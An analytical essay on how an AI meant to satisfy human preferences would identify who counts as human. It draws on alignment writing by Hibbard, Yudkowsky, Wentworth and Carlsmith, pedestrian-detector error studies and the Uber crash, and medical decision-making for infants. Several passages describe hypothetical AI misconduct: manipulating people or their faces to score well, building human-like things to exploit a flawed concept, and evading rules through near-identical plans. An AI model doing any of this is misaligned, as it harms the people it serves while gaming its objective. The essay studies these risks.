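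Hibbard himself warned that a machine told to maximize average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine with these values would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Replying to a draft of that criticism in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that it was contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In a message that June, Hibbard (2006) also complained that Yudkowsky had attacked the army's neural network, which was not part of the proposal.

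Yudkowsky answers that any machine can tell two photographs apart, but the difficulty is deciding which of them counts as a smile. Two different rules fit all the training faces, one that includes the tiny pictures and one that leaves them out. The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone cataloguing paintings, for example, might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is made of paint.

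The word "human" can refer to a person or to a picture of one. A program that writes captions should describe a photograph of a crowd as "people", but an AI built to satisfy human preferences should not count the images in the photograph as humans, because images have no preferences. If the AI learned the word from labelled photographs, all its examples of humans were pictures, so the labels would give it no reason to apply the word to people rather than to pictures of them.

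A further objection applies even if the machine learns exactly what a smile is. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, Yudkowsky argues, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Hibbard had amended the proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky thinks this would only change what the machine copies, from smiling faces to things that resemble programmers saying yes.

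In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later admitted that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but called it "moot" because this was the real error. His concession is close to Yudkowsky's point about wiring up faces, and has little to do with whether a machine can recognise a face.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes two changes to address the admitted error. The AI judges possible futures by the values people hold now, so it gains nothing by altering those values. It also uses a list of the people who exist now, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. This approach relies less on learning, because designers compile the list, whereas Hibbard had earlier wanted machines to "constantly relearn to recognize humans and their emotions".

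A fixed list goes out of date as people are born. Hibbard suggests that existing members could decide by consensus who joins, so that beings "created by novel means" could be let in if they deserve it. People would then decide the boundary cases instead of leaving them to an AI's inductive bias, which seems right for a question about values. But the book's equations don't include this step, and "ask us" is open to the same regress as "ask me".

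### When the idea matches nothing in the AI's model

Even perfect learning might not be enough, because the idea the AI is trying to learn could refer to something that doesn't exist. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If the AI adopts the person's world model, that model will include ghosts to please, but the AI will make poor predictions. If it keeps its own, better model, that model will contain nothing the wish could refer to.

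People's ideas of what a human is may have the same defect. Suppose someone believes that a human is a body with a soul, and asks an AI to serve every such being. If the AI's world model contains bodies and brains but no souls, the instruction taken literally covers nobody, though that is surely not what the person wants. People who stop believing in souls generally go on treating the same neighbours as human, which suggests that they never relied on the soul to decide who was human. For ordinary neighbours, the AI can safely go by whom the person treats as human and ignore the person's theory. For a being that the theory and the person's practice might classify differently, such as a running copy of someone's mind, the AI would have to guess how the person would revise the idea.

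Studying people's choices won't always supply the missing information. *The Pointers Problem* notes that people care about strangers they will never meet or affect, so nothing they do can reveal how much those strangers matter to them. Asking people has a similar flaw. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its news photographs show mass graves, but doesn't notice the killing in worlds where the news never covers it. The AI concludes that people prefer massacres to be hidden. An AI that asks whom it should count could make the same mistake about anyone its pictures leave out.

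### Would any good predictor find the category?

Wentworth thinks some human ideas, unlike "ghost", match patterns in the world. Trees, for example, recur all over the Earth, and you can learn about others by examining one. *The Pointers Problem* argues that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise this pattern, because it helps with prediction.

Suppose a shop window contains four people with a skin temperature of 34 degrees and four mannequins at 20. Someone who guesses 27 for all eight is wrong by 7 degrees each time, so the average squared error is 49. If they learn which ones are people, they can get every temperature right. If they learn only which ones wear hats, and two people and two mannequins do, the error is still 49. Knowing which ones are human also helps to predict movement, speech, diet and much else, so a system trained to predict the shop will predict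 better if it separates people from mannequins, whether or not anyone labels them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because those concepts help them predict the world. "Human" looks like one of the better candidates for such a concept, because humans share a body plan, a way of developing and the use of language, and the species that once filled the gap between humans and chimpanzees are extinct. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AIs to have deeply alien concepts, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky has replied that they probably disagree more about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI at anything its builders intend, even when the AI has a suitable concept.

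The two views about learning "human" are easier to reconcile than they seem. A good predictor will learn the cluster of ordinary people, and Yudkowsky's examples are all at or beyond the edge of that cluster. The predictor might also learn a sharper category, such as living members of the species *Homo sapiens*, which clearly includes Schiavo and excludes every robot and upload. Designers who chose this category would have far fewer boundary cases, but they would first have to decide that biology is what they care about, and many people would say it isn't.

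Language models change the argument in another way, because their training text covers far more than labelled pictures of the living and the dead. It includes the court battle over Schiavo, centuries of writing about souls and statues, and philosophical debates about uploads, which nobody has yet made. A current model will explain that a mannequin isn't a human and that a man asleep under a coat is. It can also explain what people disagree about when it comes to uploads, and why. The ancient Greek pictures held no trace of the considerations that matter for Schiavo, but a language model's training text contains most of them. The model still can't learn a verdict from the text if people never reached one.

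### Knowing what people mean and aiming at it

A model's good answers about who is human are evidence that it has learned the concept, but they don't show that its goal uses the same concept. AI safety writers call this gap "the genie knows but doesn't care". Similarly, a tax adviser may know exactly what Parliament meant by "charity" and still use whichever reading saves the client the most money.

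In the same way, an AI could use one version of "human" to predict how people talk and a different one in its goal, like the AI that knows a mannequin will never move but still serves it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons to think the two versions will often be close. Developers first train a language model on human writing and only later train it to behave well, so concepts such as honesty are available when its motivations take shape. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made early humans aim at reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it. Researchers who look inside models also often find recognisably human concepts there, though Carlsmith warns of strong selection effects in that evidence, because people are more likely to spot a concept they already have.

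Talking to an AI is not enough to test the concept of "human" in its goal. Carlsmith describes two ways to find the picture that an image model treats as most cat-like. One is to ask the model for it, which currently produces sensible pictures of cats. The other is to search mathematically for the image that the network scores most highly as a cat. Carlsmith leans towards the search, since asking can fail even with people, who may not know what would taste best to them. For a preference-satisfying AI, the equivalent would be to search for whatever gets the highest c(i), the factor for how far something counts as human. If that turned out to be a pattern of static, the AI's ability to define "human" fluently would be little reassurance about its goal.

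### Is a slightly wrong concept good enough?

Carlsmith argues that an AI's concepts needn't match ours perfectly, because no two people have exactly the same concept of honesty, yet they can trust each other to be honest. An AI might care about "schmonesty", which agreed with honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some strange cases. The AI would be dangerous only if it met those cases and did something terrible in them. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, especially on pictures designed to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough to use on new photographs.

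How accurate an AI's concept of "human" must be depends on what the AI uses it for. Carlsmith contrasts recognising an unusual cat with creating the most cat-like thing possible, and expects that recognition can work with a much less accurate concept. Suppose an AI's concept of "human" agrees with ours for 999 out of every 1,000 things. A robot that uses it to decide when to brake will be wrong about one thing in a thousand, which is bad but may be rare enough to manage with other precautions. An AI that searches a million designs for the cheapest thing to build that counts as a contented human could have a thousand misclassified designs to choose from, and just one could lead it to build something that isn't human.

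Carlsmith is defending AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He accepts that if an AI pursues long-term outcomes and its values aren't exactly right, optimising hard enough for them would leave a world of almost no value to humans. Russell's first principle describes a preference-satisfying AI that pursues outcomes, so the reply gives little reassurance about it unless its designers limit how hard it optimises or use "human" mainly to rule plans out, as in "do nothing that would kill a human". Even then, an AI with a strong reason to pursue a forbidden plan will tend to find a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith regards this as perhaps the central problem for such rules.

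Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well AI concepts had held up outside training by 2025. Chatbots receive a much wider range of requests in use than in training, and mostly behave as their developers intended. Carlsmith also has the impression that image classifiers are reliable on unfamiliar pictures, but disclaims expertise on that research. Carlsmith calls for experiments that train a system on one range of cases and test it on another.

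For "human", such an experiment could use statues, people in animal costumes, faces on television and swimmers with only their heads above water. These cases are odd, but people agree on the answers, so the system's answers could be marked right or wrong. There is no agreed answer for Schiavo. A system that matched the majority in a survey would have correctly predicted an opinion, but the majority could be wrong.

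It could, however, learn from examples that people would disagree about her, since that is an ordinary fact about people. An AI that recognises a disputed case can ask people about it before acting, or treat the patient as a person in the meantime. Yudkowsky mentions that cautious policy without objecting to it. The policy would do less well against the warehouse of contented loudspeakers, because an AI that treated every doubtful thing as a person would have a reason to build them.

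## How often do today's machines mistake objects for people, or miss people?

Driverless cars and street cameras already have to decide which shapes are people. The right answer is almost always undisputed, so researchers can count the mistakes, which they couldn't do for a patient whose status is in dispute. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight research detectors on street photographs. The best missed about 5% of adults and the worst more than 40%, and all eight missed children more often than adults. Complete driverless cars, which have several sensors and many chances to detect each person, injure far fewer pedestrians than those figures might suggest.

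### Where to set the cut-off

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) explains that a pedestrian detector analyses camera images and attaches a confidence score to each prediction. A woman in daylight might get 0.93 and a child in shadow 0.31. Engineers choose a cut-off, and the system ignores anything that scores below it. With a lower cut-off, the system finds more people but also mistakes more objects for people.

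The table gives invented counts for a camera that passes 100 people and 900 other upright shapes, such as posts, bins and posters.

| Cut-off | People found | People missed | Objects taken for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 90 |

The miss rate, the share of people missed, falls from 30 per cent to 1 per cent down the table, while false alarms rise from 1 to 90. The best row depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a person is five times as bad as a false alarm, the middle row does the least harm, at 59 units, compared with 151 for the top row and 95 for the bottom one. If missing a person is a hundred times as bad, the bottom row is best by far, at 190 units, compared with 1,009 for the middle row and 3,001 for the top one.

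The share of false alarms also depends on how many people and objects are in view. In a storeroom with one person and 900 objects, about 90 of every 91 things the same detector flags at the lowest cut-off will be objects, even though it is no worse at telling people from objects.

Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better detector or more evidence, and a moving car gets more evidence with every frame. But misses in successive frames aren't independent, because a child who is too small or too dark to detect in one frame will usually be so in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed 20 per cent of people would miss the same person in five consecutive frames only about once in 3,000 cases.

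### Pictures that pass for people

Early in 2026, news outlets reported that a driverless car had made an emergency stop after mistaking life-size actors in a film advertisement on the side of a bus for pedestrians. The account came from John McDermid, a software expert at York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles. The advertisement was for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a 2015 film. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* blamed Waymo, the American robotaxi company, but acknowledged further down that McDermid had named no company and given no date. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which credits The Telegraph, mentions only "a driverless vehicle". The mistake is plausible, but the only evidence is McDermid's second-hand account, which may describe a prototype from ten years earlier.

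A similar case from China is much better documented. In November 2018 a traffic camera system in Ningbo mistook a portrait in an advertisement on a passing bus for a jaywalker. The portrait showed Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric, and the system put her face on a large street screen that the city used to shame offenders. The police admitted the error on social media, and according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* they deleted the picture and promised a complete upgrade. Tang (2018), in *AI mistakes bus side ad for famous CEO charges her with jaywalking*, also relies on the police statement.

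The Ningbo system correctly recognised Dong's face but wrongly concluded that Dong was standing in the road. A preference-satisfying AI that made the same mistake would attribute the bus's movements to a real person rather than add an imaginary person to its list of humans. It might then infer that Dong likes to cross against the lights.

Researchers have also caused this kind of mistake on purpose. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630. When the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, the Mobileye device gave false warnings and the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour, even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors that could in principle have shown that the figure had no depth. A stop sign shown for half a second in a video advertisement made the Tesla stop in the middle of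 the road.

The likely cause is that a good projection has the outlines, edges and colours of a real pedestrian, and the training photographs included no projections labelled as fake. To fix this, the researchers trained separate checks on an object's lighting, surface, depth and surroundings. These checks cut the rate at which fake road signs fooled the system from more than 80 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The Tesla system tested is now several software generations out of date, so the braking test is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often a new car makes them.

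### Cars that have to brake for dummies

Testing organisations deliberately induce one kind of false positive. They test automatic brakes with mannequins because using volunteers would be too dangerous, and a car that recognised the mannequin as plastic and drove into it would fail. Kidd and Spivey (2025) note in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* that test mannequins must meet specifications designed to make them look like people to various sensors.

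They also warn that these specifications may encourage carmakers to design for the mannequin. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since a system could become very good at stopping for the mannequin without becoming as good at stopping for real people. In the usual test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars, both the adult and the child dummy wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

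Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 car models at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. They also varied the street lighting. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average reduction in speed under the lighting that US authorities recommend for crosswalks. A figure of 100 per cent means the car stopped in time.

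| Car | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all conditions, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of 55 runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent of 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs, after slowing by more than 80 per cent. Kidd and Spivey chose difficult conditions and tested only three cars, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. But the Subaru's results show that a car on sale in 2023 could almost always avoid hitting the dummy in these conditions.

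Strips on moving knees, elbows and ankles help human drivers recognise a walking person quickly. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy wearing them under any lighting, although both had slowed for the same dummy in plain black under some conditions. Kidd and Spivey don't know why, but they suggest that the strips may have broken the figure into segments, so that the software no longer detected a whole human form.

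Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, though usually on orange or yellow cloth, which the study didn't test. Automatic braking for pedestrians is also less effective at night more generally. According to IIHS, it cuts the pedestrian crash rate by 27 per cent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

### Whom the detectors miss

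Li and colleagues ran a larger study, but they tested software on photographs instead of whole cars on a track. They took 8,311 images from four collections recorded by vehicle-mounted cameras, and had two people label the pedestrians by apparent age and gender. They included only easy cases, in which the pedestrians were at least 50 pixels high and had little or nothing in front of them. They tested eight detectors, four built for pedestrians and four for objects in general.

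On average, the detectors missed 23.75 per cent of adults and 43.89 per cent of children, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. At night, the averages rose to 37.72 per cent for adults and 63.20 per cent for children. Detectors that were more accurate overall didn't have smaller gaps. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, missed 5.24 per cent of adults and 26.06 per cent of children, a rate about five times as high. PRNet, the weakest, missed 44.69 per cent of adults and 61.25 per cent of children, a smaller gap both in percentage points and in proportion.

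Li and colleagues think size is probably the reason, since a small figure gives the detector fewer pixels. The scoring rule may also penalize small figures more. A detection counts only if the detector's box and the labelled box overlap on more than half of the total area they cover. A box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by up to a third of its width, which is nearly 20 pixels for a figure 60 pixels wide but under 10 for a figure 30 pixels wide. Some of the "missed" children may have had a box slightly in the wrong place, which would be a less serious error for a car than having no box at all.

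A lower cut-off would detect more children but also cause more false alarms. To lower it only for children, the system would first have to identify them as children. It could instead use a lower cut-off for all small shapes, but then it would stop for more bins and hydrants.

An overall miss rate can hide a gap like this almost completely. The images contained 19,524 labelled adults and only 591 children, so the miss rate for everyone together is about 24.3 per cent. If the detector found adults just as well but missed every child, the overall miss rate would rise only to 26 per cent. An engineer who looked only at the total could easily attribute that difference to a change in the weather.

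The study's findings on skin tone have changed since it first appeared. In an early announcement, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, King's College London said that detection was just over 7.5 per cent more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. The revised paper gives average miss rates of 30.15 per cent for light-skinned people and 29.71 per cent for dark-skinned people, which is not a significant difference. Three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. The revised figures rest on a single American image collection with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* still cites earlier work that found more misses among people with darker skin. On present evidence, the age gap is large and consistent, while any gap by skin tone seems to depend on the detector and the data.

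The detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate by day. At night they missed 36.57 per cent of women and 33.20 per cent of men, a small but significant gap.

Neither study covers wheelchair users. Li and colleagues labelled only age, gender and skin tone, and Kidd and Spivey used an upright adult dummy. There is good reason to test detection of wheelchair users separately, because a seated figure is lower than a standing one and partly hidden by wheels. The death of a woman who was pushing a bicycle also suggests the need for separate tests.

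### A woman whom the software kept reclassifying

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the crash, but it never classed her as a pedestrian.

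| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
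| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software's predictions of movement depended on the class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software also stopped using its record of where the object had been, so it couldn't work out that the woman was walking steadily across the road. In effect, it treated her as a succession of new objects. This was an individuation error as well as a false negative, with one person split into several over time rather than across accounts or addresses.

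The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and at that speed it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres, even within the software's own limits on braking. The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, because the company was worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was the same trade-off as in choosing a cut-off score, but Uber made it with a delay. After the delay the car could no longer avoid her, and its design ruled out hard braking merely to soften a crash. It hit her at 39 miles per hour.

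The death had causes besides misclassification. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to disable the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Even a correct label might not have prevented the death. The software assigned no presumed destination to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

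Uber later removed the one-second delay and made the software allow for jaywalking. It also kept an object's history when the class changed, so the car could detect something crossing the road without first identifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

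### The injury record of a working fleet

Waymo's robotaxis are a better guide to current driverless cars than a 2018 prototype. By December 2025 the fleet had covered 170 million miles. The company estimates that, up to the end of 2025, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports these figures alongside its own review of 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026.

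In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle ran into a Waymo from behind. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious, but false alarms can be dangerous too. Two of the Waymos hit from behind may have braked unnecessarily. Waymo said one of them had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, which may not have existed.

Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where the car might share the blame. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The company says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the collision, faster than a human driver could have done. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the company contacted the federal road safety regulator the same day and expected an investigation. On Waymo's account the car did detect the child,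 and the doubt is about whether it should have been going more slowly.

But injury rates don't measure how often Waymo's software misses people or mistakes objects for them. A car can fail to detect a man on the far pavement, or brake for a poster on an empty street, and neither mistake will appear in the record. The figures show that a complete system can be safe even if its parts make errors.

### What carries over to a preference-satisfying AI

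A self-driving car only needs to avoid hitting things, and it can often do that without knowing whether something is a mannequin, a dog or a woman with a bicycle. Uber's change to its tracking works because a solid object crossing the road is reason enough to brake. An AI built to satisfy human preferences has no such fallback. If, to be safe, it treated every solid object as a person, it would have to infer preferences for things that have none, such as bins.

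Even a car sometimes has to do more than avoid people. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it. It should have stayed where it was, but it pulled over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes when it should have moved. To choose correctly, each car would have needed to know that someone was under it and what that person needed. An AI built to satisfy human preferences would constantly have to work out what people need.

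A car's journey also goes no better if the car puts human-looking objects on the pavement or finds a plan that harms people its cameras can't detect. The errors counted here therefore arise from chance and bad lighting, whereas the earlier worry was about errors that an AI's search for high-scoring plans would favour. The closest thing to a pressure towards error in these cases came from Uber's engineers, who made the car slower to respond to real hazards because they found false alarms a nuisance.

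For that reason, a low error rate on the road would be weak evidence that a powerful preference-satisfying AI was safe. A high error rate wouldn't prove that such an AI was unsafe either, because a car may have two seconds to identify a shape in the dark, while an AI planning a city's housing could take a month and send someone to knock on doors.

Detectors miss people who are small, badly lit or unusually dressed. If a group is rare in the test images, missing its members barely changes the total number of errors, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the total. There is no obvious reason why a person detector inside a more capable AI would avoid this problem if it learned from examples in the same way, though it might miss different groups.

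An AI built to satisfy human preferences could also mistake pictures of people, such as those in bus advertisements, for real people, and this would matter more than it does for a car. Such pictures are a problem for a car only when they appear near the road, but the AI might take in every poster, screen and photograph in a city. If there were a hundred million such images and it mistook 1 per cent of them for separate people, it would count two million people in a city of one million.

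## What should the AI do for infants and people with impaired minds?

A home robot sees a baby crawling towards the top of a staircase. It correctly detects the baby as a person, so c(i), the factor for how far something counts as human, is 1. The robot must still estimate u(i), how well each outcome meets the baby's preferences. The usual method of inferring preferences from behaviour fails badly here.

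### A baby at the top of the stairs

Suppose the robot thinks two wishes equally likely: the baby wants to go over the edge, or it wants to stay on the landing. In both cases, getting its wish is worth 1 unit more to the baby than not getting it. Under the Boltzmann rule, a baby that wants to go over will crawl towards the edge with probability

e^β / (e^β + 1)

where β is how reliably the baby picks what it wants. A baby that wants to stay will crawl towards the edge only by mistake, with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). Because the robot began at even odds, the first expression is also its credence, once it has seen the baby crawl, that the baby wants to go over.

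If the robot sets β at 3, which might suit a fairly careful adult, it misreads the baby and becomes 95 per cent sure that the baby wants to go over the edge. A preference-satisfying AI would then have a reason to open the stair gate. If the robot sets β at 0.1, treating the baby's movements as nearly random, it is only 52.5 per cent sure and has learned almost nothing from them.

A low β doesn't stay safe, because each further crawl towards the edge multiplies the odds by e^0.1. After 30 crawls, the robot is back to 95 per cent confidence. The rule treats every crawl as a separate choice with its own chance of error, but a baby who doesn't understand drops will make the same mistake every time.

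A better robot would consider a third possibility, that the baby wants to reach the cat at the foot of the stairs and doesn't know it could fall. If the robot starts with equal credence in all three and β is 3, it ends up giving 49 per cent each to wanting to fall and wanting the cat, and 2 per cent to wanting to stay. Watching the baby crawl further won't help the robot choose between the first two, because both predict the crawling equally well. To tell them apart, it must already know that babies don't understand stairs and that hardly anyone wants to fall down them.

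Behaviour alone couldn't settle what the mannequins wanted either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also notes that everyday choices are little guide to what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. One remedy is to aim at people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, safety and close relationships. Most people agree on the core of that list, and it makes the baby's case easy to decide. But a robot that shuts the gate because falls are bad for babies is no longer simply satisfying preferences. Russell's first principle mentions only preferences, so its defenders would need to show that the baby in some sense wants the gate closed.

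### What would the baby want if it knew more?

The AI's designers could have it consider what a baby would want if the baby understood that stairs are dangerous. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that their wishes then agreed.

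Fred is still recognisably Fred after learning one extra fact, but a six-month-old who understands gravity, fractures and hospitals is hardly a six-month-old any more. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should stop at conclusions the friend would readily accept if someone explained them. A baby can't accept or reject an explanation, and Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception that society already makes.

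Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if an AI gave every individual their own extrapolated wish. Infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might not want to be rescued in the usual sense. An AI that served an infant's wishes too literally could turn it into a vastly more capable infant instead of an adult. The idea that babies should become adults comes from their genes and their parents, and it isn't in the mind of a six-month-old. Similarly, an AI that started from the present wishes of a contented man with dementia might find no wish to get his memory back.

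For this reason among others, Yudkowsky prefers a collective procedure. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where they strongly agree, so nearly all adults' wish for babies to grow up would count. The main argument is that people could undo a mistaken choice of this procedure, because it could later hand control to individuals. If the AI instead began by giving each individual control of their own affairs, nobody could change the arrangement, so the programmers would need to have defined "individual" correctly on the first try.

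One objection is that this overrules the people it is supposed to help. Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was uncomfortable that it could coerce individuals who disagreed. Yudkowsky concedes that if it is always wrong to impose on people without their consent, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows it. He also concedes that a later civilisation might let infants go their own way and condemn the plan to stop them. But he argues that because he is unsure, he should choose the option that others can correct, perhaps with a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can veto it.

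That defence depends on the majority being willing to correct itself. Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. People with impaired minds have particular reason to worry, because elected governments in the United States and Scandinavia sterilised tens of thousands of people in the twentieth century, many because of intellectual disability. Yudkowsky could reply that those majorities knew too little and had not thought enough, and that extrapolation should fix this, but nobody can confirm in advance that it would. The collective answer is easier to accept for babies, because no one can leave them to their own choices and adults inevitably shape their wishes.

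Babies would also have some influence of their own, because the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes go into the procedure, includes everyone alive. A baby could grow up to want many different things, which Yudkowsky calls spread. Under rules that the essay proposes and then partly withdraws, as spread increases, a wish for something to happen loses weight much faster than a wish for something not to happen. So the baby would have little say in what kind of world gets built. But nearly every adult it might become would object to having fallen down the stairs, and that objection would carry weight.

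### Why include people who can't take part?

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives four reasons for including very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients whom doctors could revive:

- Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring those of powerless dead people.
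- They will live in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out.
- "Everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without bargaining.

These reasons don't protect everyone equally. An orphan may have no relatives to take offence, and a dying patient won't see much of the future. The simple boundary covers both, but a commenter on the entry doubts that it is the obvious one and lists alternatives such as everyone who has ever lived, or people weighted by their current influence. Arbital also leaves other mammals out of the base partly because they aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry about it. Babies aren't sponsoring it either, so most of the case for including them rests on the moral judgement that it is wrong to ignore people because they are powerless.

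Including a baby in the base settles that it counts, but the AI must still work out what to do for it.

### How people decide for one another now

Hospitals and courts face a smaller version of this problem every day. They usually test for capacity, the ability to understand a particular decision and weigh its consequences. When an adult loses capacity, a surrogate, normally a close relative, tries to make the choice the patient would have made. This is called substituted judgement. It respects the values the patient used to hold, so two patients with the same illness can get different treatment.

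The surrogate may guess wrongly, or relatives may disagree about what the patient would have said, as Terri Schiavo's did. Even a correct guess can be troubling. Suppose a healthy woman writes that she would refuse antibiotics if she ever had dementia. Later she has dementia and catches pneumonia, but she plainly enjoys her lunch and her music. Substituted judgement favours following her earlier refusal, while an AI that watched only her present behaviour would favour treating her.

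A baby has no earlier preferences to consult. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, ask whether its future preferences could be used instead. They distinguish what the future adult would choose if they could visit the present from what that adult will later be glad someone chose. The two can differ because the decision helps shape who the adult becomes. Some choices are self-reinforcing, meaning the adult is more likely to approve of whichever option the child got, while others are self-negating, meaning the adult tends to wish for the option the child didn't get.

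One example is Hannah, whose story comes from a real British case. At 12 she refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and at 18 said she was glad she did. Had she died at 13, she could not have later approved of or regretted anything, so evidence about later approval comes only from survivors. Forcing the operation on her might also have hardened her opposition.

Self-reinforcing choices are more dangerous when an AI makes them. An AI whose score depended on a child's later approval could raise the child to approve of whatever it had done. Hibbard's remedy for this kind of manipulation was to judge outcomes by people's current values, but a baby has hardly any values yet.

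Wilkinson and colleagues think that predicting future preferences is probably inappropriate for people who have never had capacity and never will, and that carers should act in the patient's best interests. This means choosing what would most promote the patient's welfare, while giving some weight to what they seem to want now. The standard applies to everyone, including newborns. Its weakness is that someone else decides what is good for the patient, and that person may be self-serving or fail to imagine that a very different life could be good.

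The UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for disabled adults. According to UN News (2014), it said that people with cognitive impairments must have support to make their own decisions, and that others must not decide for them even in their supposed best interests. The committee pointed out that states often use mental capacity assessments to deny people legal capacity, and with it the right to vote or marry. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) classes a system as substitute decision-making if, for example, it removes someone's legal capacity for even a single decision. The committee has not softened its position since, and a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes its recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and adopt supported decision-making.

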